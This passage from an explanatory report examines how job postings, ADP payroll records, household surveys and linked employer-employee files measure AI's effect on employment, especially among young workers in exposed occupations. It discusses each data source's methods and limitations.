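| Coverage | More than 220,000 websites; over 435 million US postings since 2010 | Postings on Indeed only, from February 2020 |
| Detail | Full text, occupation, industry, seniority and location of each posting | One figure for each of 55 sectors, plus national and local totals |
| Frequency | A date on each posting, which researchers usually group by month or quarter | Daily figures, updated weekly |
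| Access | Paid license | Free |

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indeed lets anyone reuse the index with credit. Reusing the copy on FRED requires Indeed's permission. On September 23, 2026, FRED's national series ran to September 18. Wang and colleagues' Lightcast data end in June 2025, and their paper is dated May 2026. Most of that gap is presumably the time it takes to analyze millions of texts. The Indeed index is better for a quick reading, but only Lightcast's text can show whether the work itself has changed.

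### A study of nine million US postings

Wang and colleagues asked whether employers were advertising fewer AI-exposed jobs or changing the tasks in the jobs they still advertised. Lightcast had more than 188 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025, too many to run through a language model, so they took a sample. They grouped each half-year's postings by occupation, industry and seniority, dropped groups with fewer than 20 postings, and drew a random 5% of the remaining postings, for a total of 9,373,092.

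A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracted three to ten tasks from each posting and matched each task to a skill that Lightcast had found in the text. A second model, GPT-5 nano, then rated each task 1, 0.5 or 0 on essentially the same scale as the beta score. Tasks that require a specialized skill, such as a programming language, count twice as much as tasks that require a common one. The result is a beta for each posting, based on the employer's task list instead of O*NET's.

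For example, an advertisement for a senior technical consultant produced eight tasks, seven with a weight of 2 and one with a weight of 1, for a total of 15. A language model alone could speed up six of the tasks, which have a combined weight of 11. The other two, with a combined weight of 4, would need extra software and count half. The score is (11 + 0.5 × 4)/15, or 0.87. An advertisement for a retail sales associate scored less than 0.1.

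The average score fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterward. To explain the change, Wang and colleagues treat the average as the sum, over all cells, of each cell's share of postings (w) times its mean score (E). The change since 2021 then has three parts:

ΔĒ = Σ Δw × E₀ + Σ w₀ × ΔE + Σ Δw × ΔE

The first sum is reallocation, the effect of employers advertising a different mix of jobs. The second is redesign, the effect of changes in the tasks within comparable jobs. The third is the interaction between them.

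Suppose analysts account for 40% of postings and score 0.6, while warehouse jobs account for 60% and score 0.2. The average is 0.36. Later, analysts' share falls to 35% and their score to 0.56, while warehouse jobs still score 0.2, so the average falls to 0.326. Reallocation contributes −0.020 to the change, redesign −0.016 and the interaction +0.002.

Wang and colleagues report each part as a share of the three parts' combined size, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example, reallocation would be 0.020/0.038, or 53%. These are their results from the third quarter of 2023 onward:

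| Seniority | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Reallocation is the larger part at every level, but it reflects changes in shares of postings. The figure could be negative even if employers advertised more analyst jobs, as long as their other postings grew faster.

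Reallocation and redesign began to pull the average down in the third quarter of 2023, around the time businesses gained access to products such as ChatGPT Enterprise. Wang and colleagues call the timing consistent with AI adoption but do not claim that AI caused the shift. Among senior jobs, reallocation turned negative in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started it. High interest rates are one candidate, since finance, information and professional services have high exposure scores and are highly sensitive to borrowing costs. When the researchers repeated the calculation within each industry, redesign hardly changed, and reallocation was smaller but still negative. That rules out a simple shift between industries, but not a slowdown in which a bank cuts analyst vacancies before branch vacancies.

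The redesign result is more novel but easier to doubt. Employers may be dropping tasks that AI now does, such as first drafts of reports. But they may also be describing the same work differently, especially if AI writes the advertisement. "Works closely with clients" scores lower than "writes client reports", even if the new hire will do both.

### The same question in China

Chen and colleagues studied Chinese job postings from January 2022 to June 2026. They built a catalog of 44,479 tasks from employers' phrases, scored each task for how much of it a language model could take over, and searched for the tasks in every posting. Their scores, averaged by occupation, correlate at 0.73 to 0.79 with leading exposure measures built from US data.

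The researchers compared postings on the two largest platforms in the last quarter of 2023 with those in January to April 2026. Occupations with higher exposure scores lost more of their share of postings. On average, an occupation with a score 0.1 higher lost about 12% more of its share (a slope of −1.33). Individual occupations varied widely around that average (the correlation was only −0.25).

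This agrees with the US evidence on reallocation, but Chen and colleagues found almost no redesign. The exposed tasks became rarer because the occupations that contain them shrank. Within the surviving occupations, the mix of tasks stayed about the same.

The two studies' results may differ because the Chinese comparison starts in late 2023, after the US figures had begun to show job redesign. The Chinese researchers also grouped tasks into 697 broad categories, so their measure would miss a swap between two tasks in the same category. Or Chinese employers may have changed their jobs less. So far, the evidence is much stronger for the shift away from exposed occupations than for the change in tasks within them.

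China's economy was also changing for reasons other than AI. Chen and colleagues note that sales-related work contracted sharply, which a weak economy could explain as well as AI could. The average exposure of posted work still fell when they excluded real estate, construction, and information and software. Their data overrepresent information and software, which accounts for 13.0% of the postings but 1.7% of employment in the 2020 census, and include almost no agricultural work.

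### Software and customer service in 2026

Software postings have been rising from a low level. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) lists 72.1 for May 1, 2026, up about 7% from 67.4 on December 5, 2025. The December figure comes from an older FRED page, and Indeed may have revised it since. A June snapshot from Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the company's research arm, put software at about 73 and all postings at 101.0.

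The trend in job postings depends on the starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software postings grew by almost 15% after Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in late February 2025, while all postings fell by 7%. Yet software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level. Postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI between May 2022 and May 2026, but in the last year of that period the more exposed occupations generally recovered the most. The lab suggests that coding agents may have raised demand for developers, but it cautions that the timing doesn't prove this.

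The recovery did not extend to every technical job. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that software postings rose by 0.8% in the year to January 23, 2026, while postings in data and analytics fell by 10.1%. In November, Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled. By then, however, total US postings on Indeed had stopped falling year on year after almost four years of declines, as Berger (2026) noted in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*.

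Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 71% of the increase in software postings to senior roles. A separate analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 69.3% of all software postings were senior in the first quarter of 2026, so if both analyses define "senior" the same way, junior and senior software postings grew at about the same rate. Across all occupations, however, senior postings rose by 13.5% between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, while mid-level postings fell by 6.7% and entry-level postings by 6.3%.

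Claims about entry-level postings also depend on how each source defines the label. Indeed classifies 46% of US postings as entry-level. Only 7% of postings in Wang and colleagues' sample count as junior, because Lightcast labels a job junior only if its title or text clearly says so and otherwise labels it intermediate.

FRED Trends' *Customer Service Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an unofficial copy of the series, gives 84.3 for August 1, 2025, about 16% below the February 2020 level and a smaller fall than in software. That reading predates most of the 2026 recovery, so it can't show whether customer service shared in it. Customer service would be a useful comparison because it also has high exposure scores but, unlike software, has little obvious reason to grow when AI makes the work cheaper.

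### Freelance marketplaces after ChatGPT

The first signs of substitution in posting data came from freelance marketplaces, websites where clients advertise short jobs such as translating a document or designing a logo. Clients can stop hiring freelancers at any time without paying severance, so demand there can respond to a new tool much faster than demand for employees.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts on a large marketplace. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by about 21% relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The short-term effects of generative artificial intelligence on employment*, followed individual freelancers and found that those in exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These losses may be smaller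 partly because freelancers can bid for other kinds of work when demand for one kind falls.

In a later study, *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) estimated that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell 20–50% below its expected path, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and coding posts were more complex and paid more.

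These marketplaces gave an early signal, within months of the release, but they were a poor guide to what would happen to employees, at least over the next two years. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers' earnings did not change over roughly the same period. A freelance job is often a single task that a client can hand entirely to a chatbot. An employee usually has many tasks, and an employer who automates one still needs someone for the rest.

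### Why postings and hires diverge

The number of people employers hire can be written as

H = A × v × f + R

The number of hires depends on the number of advertisements (A), the number of vacancies behind each one (v), the share of those vacancies that employers fill (f), and the number of people hired without an advertisement (R). Posting data measure only A, so a change in any of the others can break the link between advertisements and hires.

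**Vacancies per advertisement.** A hospital may use one advertisement to recruit forty nurses. If it used to post one for each ward and now posts one for the whole hospital, the number of postings drops sharply even though hiring stays the same.

The Chinese dataset grew from 30 million postings in 2022 to 287 million in 2025. Some of that growth was real and some came from wider platform coverage. Chen and colleagues cannot fully separate the two, so they compare shares within each platform rather than totals. Indeed's index has a different weakness, because it falls if employers move their advertisements to a competitor.

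Job advertisements can fall without hiring falling if employers find more people through referrals. Suppose that 1,000 advertisements lead to 800 hires and employers find another 200 people through referrals. If advertisements fall by 20% and nothing else changes, total hires fall by 16%, from 1,000 to 840. If employers instead find the missing 160 people through referrals, total hires stay at 1,000. Employers could switch to referrals if AI-written applications make public advertisements too much trouble.

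**Unfilled postings.** Some employers advertise to collect résumés or to test the market, and AI has made this easier. In an experiment on an online labor market, Emma Wiles and John Horton (2025) offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were about 20% more likely to post a job and spent about 40% less time writing it, but were about 18% less likely to hire anyone for a job they posted. The extra posts therefore produced almost no extra hires (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98).

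If the same thing happened across the economy, employers would make 18% fewer hires from the same number of postings. The effect is probably smaller for permanent jobs, because a manager usually needs a budget before advertising one. Easier drafting also doesn't readily explain the recovery in software postings on Indeed, since total postings fell over the same period, unless software employers adopted these tools much faster than everyone else.

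Official vacancy figures can diverge from hires too. Irwin reports that the US job openings rate reached 4.6% in October 2026, up from a low of 4.0% in December 2025, yet the hiring rate did not change in October.

A fall in postings is good evidence of weaker recruitment if it appears in several sources, is larger in exposed occupations than in others in the same industry, and does not coincide with a change in the websites covered. It is much weaker evidence about future employment, because employment holds steady if departures have fallen as much as hiring and shrinks if they haven't. Postings look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a count of the people employed.

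## What payroll records show

ADP's payroll files show who works at each client firm every month, with the worker's age, base pay and, usually, occupation. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data through June, and the new version gives a detailed account of employment in AI-exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release.

### A fixed set of firms

The researchers follow only firms that had payroll records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Within those firms they count full-time employees under 70, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. A smaller panel starts in January 2018 and shows how the same occupations were doing before the pandemic.

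The set of firms has to stay the same because ADP's customers come and go. If a hospital with 2,000 employees switches to another payroll company, 2,000 workers disappear from ADP's files without losing their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total US payroll employment grew by 3.1%, but employment fell by 3.7% in the sample that lets firms enter and leave.

A fixed panel is biased toward firms that survive, because firms that close drop out. Employment in the fixed panel grew by 6.3%, twice the national rate. The panel also leaves out every company founded after January 2021, and small new firms may be hiring some of the young people whom older firms no longer recruit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave, but both samples include few very small ADP customers.

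### Where the 19% comes from

Across all ages, employment in the panel rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure divides one by the other:

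1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Their employment in exposed jobs has fallen by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

About 57% of the age group worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. Out of every 1,000 young workers, that is 570 in exposed jobs and 430 in the rest:

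| | November 2022 | June 2026 | If exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The total fell by 2%, which matches the 1.9% fall in the panel. The last column assumes that the firms would have employed 10% more young people in total. This assumption is plausible for the panel, where employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%, but less so for the country, where total employment grew by about 3%.

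Some of the 43 extra workers in less exposed jobs may also have otherwise found exposed ones. At the extreme, AI could have changed which jobs young people hold without changing how many have one. Both groups would then have shrunk by 2% without AI, leaving 559 young people in exposed jobs, so the actual 507 would be a shortfall of about 9%. The shortfall AI caused could lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them if something else caused part of the split.

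The fall extends beyond a few large occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 rose in about 60% of the occupations in the least exposed fifth but in only about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth.

### Older workers and automating uses

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The second column of the table gives the long-difference estimates from the panel that starts in 2018. The third column shows how much worse employment did in occupations where automating use of Claude was one standard deviation higher.

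| Age | Most exposed fifth minus least exposed | Each standard deviation of automating use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.8 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 |

In the second column, only the youngest group's estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the third column, the second-youngest group's estimate is as well.

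Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat older workers as a kind of control group, because a collapse in demand for software or accounting would presumably have reduced employment at every age. But a hiring freeze hurts new workers first, so a general freeze in exposed occupations would also produce a gap that fades with age.

The third column, the estimate for automating use, is harder to explain without AI because it controls for the occupation's total use of Claude and its assisting use. It therefore distinguishes occupations where people hand whole tasks to the model from those where they just use it a lot. Assisting use shows no clear link with young workers' employment. For workers aged 41 to 49, one standard deviation more assisting use is associated with 2.4 points more employment growth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer Claude data that include business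 use, the automating estimate for the youngest group was −8.4 points.

The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and manuals more easily than knowledge people pick up on the job, and recent graduates have mostly the first kind. To test this, they had an AI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on book knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on experience. However, the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. AI may be replacing what colleges teach, or graduates may be having a bad few years for some other reason, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

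Employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest Claude use relative to workforce size, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This would be expected if AI were the cause, but heavy-use states probably differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would be more convincing, but the researchers can't do this because ADP removes the firms' identities from the data.

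### Hiring, departures and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues record a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. They add up twelve months of each and divide each total by the group's headcount a year earlier.

Since 2022, young people in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers, and the drop is at least as large as for those in the least exposed jobs. If employers had been dismissing young staff to replace them with AI, separations in exposed jobs should have risen, or at least fallen by less. The gap between the two groups instead comes from weaker hiring of young people into the most exposed jobs.

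A hiring cut shows up faster in headcount for ages 22 to 25 because workers age out of the group. The group covers four birth years, so about a quarter of it turns 26 each year, or about 2% a month. If another 3% leave their employers each month, headcount gets halfway to its new level about 13 months after the cut, compared with 23 months if nobody aged out.

This sensitivity also makes false alarms more likely. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labor market at 22 or later, and a general hiring slowdown could shrink the group of young workers in these jobs even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the rate needed to replace those who leave the group, and that this has not happened to other workers. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a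 degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is smaller and more volatile.

Pay has hardly changed, and inflation-adjusted base salaries followed similar paths at every age and level of exposure. Averages can mislead, because when employers hire fewer beginners, the remaining workers are more experienced and better paid. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers. Starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious relationship with exposure.

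Base pay may have changed less than headcount because wages tend to fall slowly and employers prefer to leave a post empty rather than offer less for it. The data may also miss the adjustment, because ADP's base pay excludes bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which make up more of the package in well-paid exposed jobs. Either way, headcount has been much more informative than base pay for an early-warning system.

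### How the headline figure changed

The three main versions of the study led with three different numbers, and the first two measure something different from the third.

| Version | Data through | Headline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple ratio, no adjustment |

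On the simple ratio, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. That is a little under 0.4 points a month, compared with almost 0.5 a month between November 2022 and July 2025, so the gap kept widening but no faster than before. The sequence 13, 16 and 19 suggests a steady three-point increase at each step, but those figures are not all calculated the same way.

The older measure, the within-firm comparison, excludes the effects of anything that affects a whole firm in a given month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported it in the first sentence of their findings in November 2025. In the new version, they say they prefer the simple ratio because it requires no modeling choices.

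There was a second reason. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, acknowledge that the new occupation codes made the firm-adjusted estimates less stable. An appendix to the revised paper shows by how much. These are the shortfalls for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth, converted from logarithms to percentages:

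| Firm-adjusted estimate | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | 11% | 10% |
| June 2026 data, same rules for including firms | 5%, not significant | 12% |
| June 2026 data, looser rules | 7% | 11% |

The result for the most exposed fifth halved under the original rules, while the result for the second most exposed fifth barely changed. In both newer rows, the most exposed jobs did better than the second most exposed, which is unexpected if exposure to AI is driving the decline.

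The simple ratio was a reasonable choice for the lead because readers can check it with two numbers. But it still depends on the researchers' choice of base month, their split of the five groups into two and three, and their rule for missing job titles, which affects the size of the decline. The firm-adjusted figure also comes closer to measuring whether AI replaced workers. A firm that stops recruiting after losing its biggest client adds to the 19%, even though it has not replaced anyone with AI. The 19% is best quoted with the firm-adjusted estimates of 5% to 12%.

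Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the long-difference estimate for young workers from 18 points to 9. Adjustments for interest rates and remote work change it much less.

### How closely ADP's clients match the country

The panel overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. It also overrepresents occupations exposed to AI. Among women aged 22 to 25 in 2022, 66% of those in the panel worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 41% in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual household survey. Among men of that age, the figures were 51% and 34%.

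This matters because employment in exposed jobs apparently doesn't change the same way everywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP panel with the survey for 2022 to 2024, the years both cover. In the ADP panel, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the survey it was 2.2 points lower, with a margin of error from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The survey result is therefore consistent with no gap, but it appears inconsistent with one as large as ADP's.

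Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, who are more like the people on ADP's books, reduces its gap slightly to 1.9 points. The breakdown by industry for that group shows where the two sources part ways:

| Industry group | Gap in ADP | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Goods-producing | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
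| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

Payroll records and the survey agree almost exactly on professional, information and financial firms. They disagree most about schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

ADP's mix of industries explains little of this difference. Professional, information and financial firms employ 34% of the young workers in the panel and 22% of those in the survey. But weighting each industry group's ADP gap by its share of the survey shrinks the overall gap only from about 13 points to 11. This calculation is rough because exposed and less exposed jobs are spread differently across industries, but it suggests that most of the difference lies within industries. ADP's clients in education and health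 may differ from the typical school or hospital, and public administration makes up only 1.5% of the panel.

The Census Bureau changed its immigration estimates before weighting the survey's 2024 responses, and it advises against comparing totals across years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them, the survey's gap for full-time employees rose from 1.9 to 4.2 points, still less than a third of ADP's.

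The direction of the ADP result looks sound for white-collar industries, and Tucker's government records show the same direction. The size of the result probably doesn't hold nationally. But the survey data stop in 2024, and ADP's gap has grown to about 20 points since then, so a national gap could also have opened.

### What household surveys can detect

The monthly Current Population Survey is more current than the annual one but far smaller. It covers about 60,000 households, which include between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. A count of 36 people has a sampling error of about 6, or 17%, so the estimate can jump by a fifth from one month to the next even if nobody has gained or lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regularly find swings of that size, which make a decline of 11% over three and a half years easy to miss.

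Studies that use household surveys have mostly looked at larger groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs, which fits their own result for all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up about 7% of employment in ADP's data, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths, or about 4% of all workers. An 11% fall in employment in that group lowers total employment by less than 0.5%. The Yale finding is good evidence against widespread job losses, but the study could hardly have detected losses confined to recent graduates.

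Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists who developed the measure of realized exposure, also used household survey data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic found tentative evidence of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. This matches the payroll result on age group and mechanism, but it is limited confirmation because a household survey includes so few young people in each occupation.

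Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same monthly survey to look for the effect in the summer of 2026, because they thought this might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but aren't looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points but did not reveal a significant increase in 2026 either.

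Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't directly contradict the ADP study, because unemployment and employment in an occupation measure different things. An accounting graduate who can't find an accounting job and becomes a restaurant manager instead doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but payroll records show one fewer young accountant. The ADP panel suggests that something like this has happened on a large scale, since growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two-thirds of the loss in exposed ones. Their result is better evidence about how much harm graduates have suffered than about whether AI has begun to do entry-level work.

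### The monthly dashboard

Until 2026, new readings from the payroll data came only with new versions of the paper. In June of that year, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, and ADP's research arm launched a public monthly tracker. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes it. The June figures came out before July 22, so the delay is about three weeks.

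Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses a method similar to the paper's, except that its five-year window moves forward each month. The panel contains firms with ADP records for the full five years. At launch, the window ended in April 2026 and the panel covered 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with occupation codes in November 2022. A firm that joined ADP in mid-2021 can therefore enter the panel in mid-2026 with its whole history, and a firm that leaves ADP drops out of past months as well as future ones. As a result, the figure for any given month can change later, even if no employer corrects a record.

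The headline numbers compare employment with the same month a year earlier. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* post for June and Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* post for July, by ADP's chief economist, give the first two monthly updates from ADP:

| Year-over-year change | June 2026: high exposure | Least exposed | Gap | July 2026: high exposure | Least exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
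| All ages | −0.2% | +0.6% | −0.8 | +0.1% | +1.1% | −1.0 |
| Ages 22–25 | −4.3% | 0% | −4.3 | −3.0% | 0% | −3.0 |
| Ages 26–30 | −2.6% | +0.9% | −3.5 | −2.1% | +1.8% | −3.9 |

In its headline, ADP reported that employment in exposed occupations "contracted" in June and "rose slightly" in July. But the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs widened a little in July, because the less exposed jobs improved more.

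For workers aged 22 to 25, the gap narrowed by 1.3 points in one month, while it widened for those aged 26 to 30. For the annual change to go from −4.3% to −3.0%, employment in the youngest group must have done about 1.4% better between June and July 2026 than between the same months of 2025 (0.970/0.957 = 1.014). AI's effect on hiring is unlikely to have reversed that quickly. Employers may have taken on graduates a few weeks later than the year before, or the change in the panel may have affected the figure.

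The comparison group is also small. The researchers put an equal number of occupations in each fifth, regardless of how many people work in them, so the least exposed fifth has only 6.4% of employment and the most exposed has 38.3%. If young workers were distributed across the fifths in the same proportions as all workers, the least exposed fifth would contain about 22,000 of them, and one warehouse company hiring 500 would raise that total by more than 2%. A one-month change of a point or so in the gap is therefore not enough to raise or cancel an alarm, and a three- or six-month average would be a safer guide.

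Richardson also counts the consecutive months in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier. The count began in October 2023 and reached 34 in July 2026. Neighboring readings share eleven of their twelve months, so the 34 readings are not separate pieces of evidence. A drop in a single month can keep the annual change negative for a year.

The annual change in employment also lags behind turning points. If employment grows by 0.5% a month and then begins to fall by 0.5% a month, the annual figure takes about six months to drop below zero. The decline that first showed up in October 2023 must therefore have started earlier that year or in late 2022. Few firms had reorganized their work around AI by then, which is another reason to doubt that AI caused the early decline. The lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in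 exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier part mostly to causes other than AI. The payroll data thus showed a decline well before there was good reason to attribute it to AI.

The dashboard also tracks individual occupations, allowing a comparison between software and customer service that job postings could not provide. Employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives has fallen noticeably since November 2022, while employment of workers over about 30 in both occupations has mostly grown. Among stock clerks, who have low exposure to AI, employment trends differ little by age, and among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers. Interest rates or a technology slump could explain the decline among young developers, but they less easily explain the decline among young customer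 service representatives.

ADP's latest published headline figure for young workers in exposed jobs is −3.0%, for July. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the dashboard on October 21, 2026. According to its commentary, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell over the past year by 5.4% among women aged 22 to 25 and by 3.1% among men. The combined fall should lie between those two figures, so it is close to the June and July readings. In the least exposed fifth, employment fell by 3.6% among women in this age group but grew by 1.1% among men. Exposure to AI can't explain that difference, which is large enough to affect any comparison between the most and least exposed occupations.

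## What matched employer-employee records show

Matched employer-employee records let researchers check whether the employers that cut back on young staff were the ones using AI. ADP's files don't allow this because ADP removes the names of its client firms. Matched records keep a code for every worker and employer over many years, so researchers can follow people from one employer to the next and link the codes to other data, such as a firm's answers to a technology survey or a graduate's college major.

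### How the linked files work

The linked US files belong to the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program (LEHD). The wage reports behind them don't record hires or departures, so economists infer both from the quarters in which an employer's payments to a worker start and stop. Here are the records of an invented office worker at an insurer:

| Quarter | Insurer pays | Restaurant pays |
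|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | – |
| 2 | $14,000 | – |
| 3 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | – | $7,500 |
| 5 | – | $7,500 |

The files record a departure from the insurer and a hire at the restaurant, both in the third quarter. The worker held each job for only part of that quarter. Economists often exclude such partial quarters by using full-quarter earnings, which count a quarter only if the same employer also paid the person in the quarters before and after. By that measure, the worker's pay fell 46%, from $14,000 in the second quarter to $7,500 in the fourth. The insurer's payroll alone would show the departure but not the new job or the lower pay.

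The Census Bureau publishes totals from these files by state, industry and age as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It also links the files to surveys. *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, a Census working paper, uses files linked to survey answers about degrees to follow the same people for years. It finds that the pay of engineers and computer scientists grows at least as fast as other graduates' pay. This corrects an earlier study that compared graduates of different ages and found that engineers and computer scientists lose ground to other graduates as they get older.

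Denmark's monthly register, which Humlum and Vestergaard used, lists hours, occupation and industry for every job in the country since 2008. The tax authorities compile it and Statistics Denmark harmonizes it. Every Dane has a digital mailbox, so Statistics Denmark can send people a survey about AI at work and link their answers to years of their pay records.

### Young workers in the US files

Using published Census totals, Tucker found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but *You're (not) Hired* reports the same link between exposure and weaker early-career hiring across most of the economy. A slump confined to software companies is therefore an unlikely explanation.

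Something else could still have hit exposed industries, or young workers, at the same time. Tucker uses a triple difference to remove both kinds of disturbance. Here is how it works, with invented figures for the change in hires:

| | Young workers | Older workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industries | −20% | −8% | −12 points |
| Other industries | −5% | −3% | −2 points |

The triple difference is −12 minus −2, or −10 points. Comparing young workers with older ones would remove the effect of a rise in interest rates that cut hiring equally at every age in exposed industries. Comparing the two rows would remove the effect of a general reluctance to hire beginners. A change that affects beginners only in exposed industries would remain, whether or not AI caused it.

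Tucker's triple differences show some earlier shifts, around the start of the pandemic. The paper gives remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. But when ChatGPT appeared, the number of jobs that firms added for early-career workers and the number of backfill hires, which replace people who have left, both fell abruptly relative to older workers in the same industries. We would expect backfill hires to drop if employers were shrinking teams by attrition.

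Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain how quickly hiring dropped.

That speed is also hard to explain by AI, since few firms were ready to use it in place of recruits by early 2023. Some may have hired less because they expected to use AI later. Meta, Amazon and Google also made mass layoffs that winter, which put experienced people on the market just as beginners were applying. The industry totals can't separate these possibilities because they don't show which employers used AI.

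### Graduates of exposed majors

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, joined college graduation records to the wage files. They scored each major by the jobs that its graduates usually took before ChatGPT:

E(m) = Σ s(m,o) × β(o)

s(m,o) is the share of major m's recent graduates who worked in occupation o, and β(o) is that occupation's exposure score. If 40% of a major's graduates went into marketing (exposure score 0.6), 30% into sales (0.4) and 30% into other work (0.2), the major scores 0.42.

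Comparisons between occupations exaggerate losses when people move from exposed to less exposed jobs. This design avoids the problem by grouping people by field of study, so a computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job still counts in the computer science group, as employed but with lower pay.

*Graduating into Disruption* sorts majors into ten groups by AI exposure. For the most exposed group, it reports that the chance of having any job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%. According to Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, about half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, and the other half came from moves to different industries, mainly low-wage ones.

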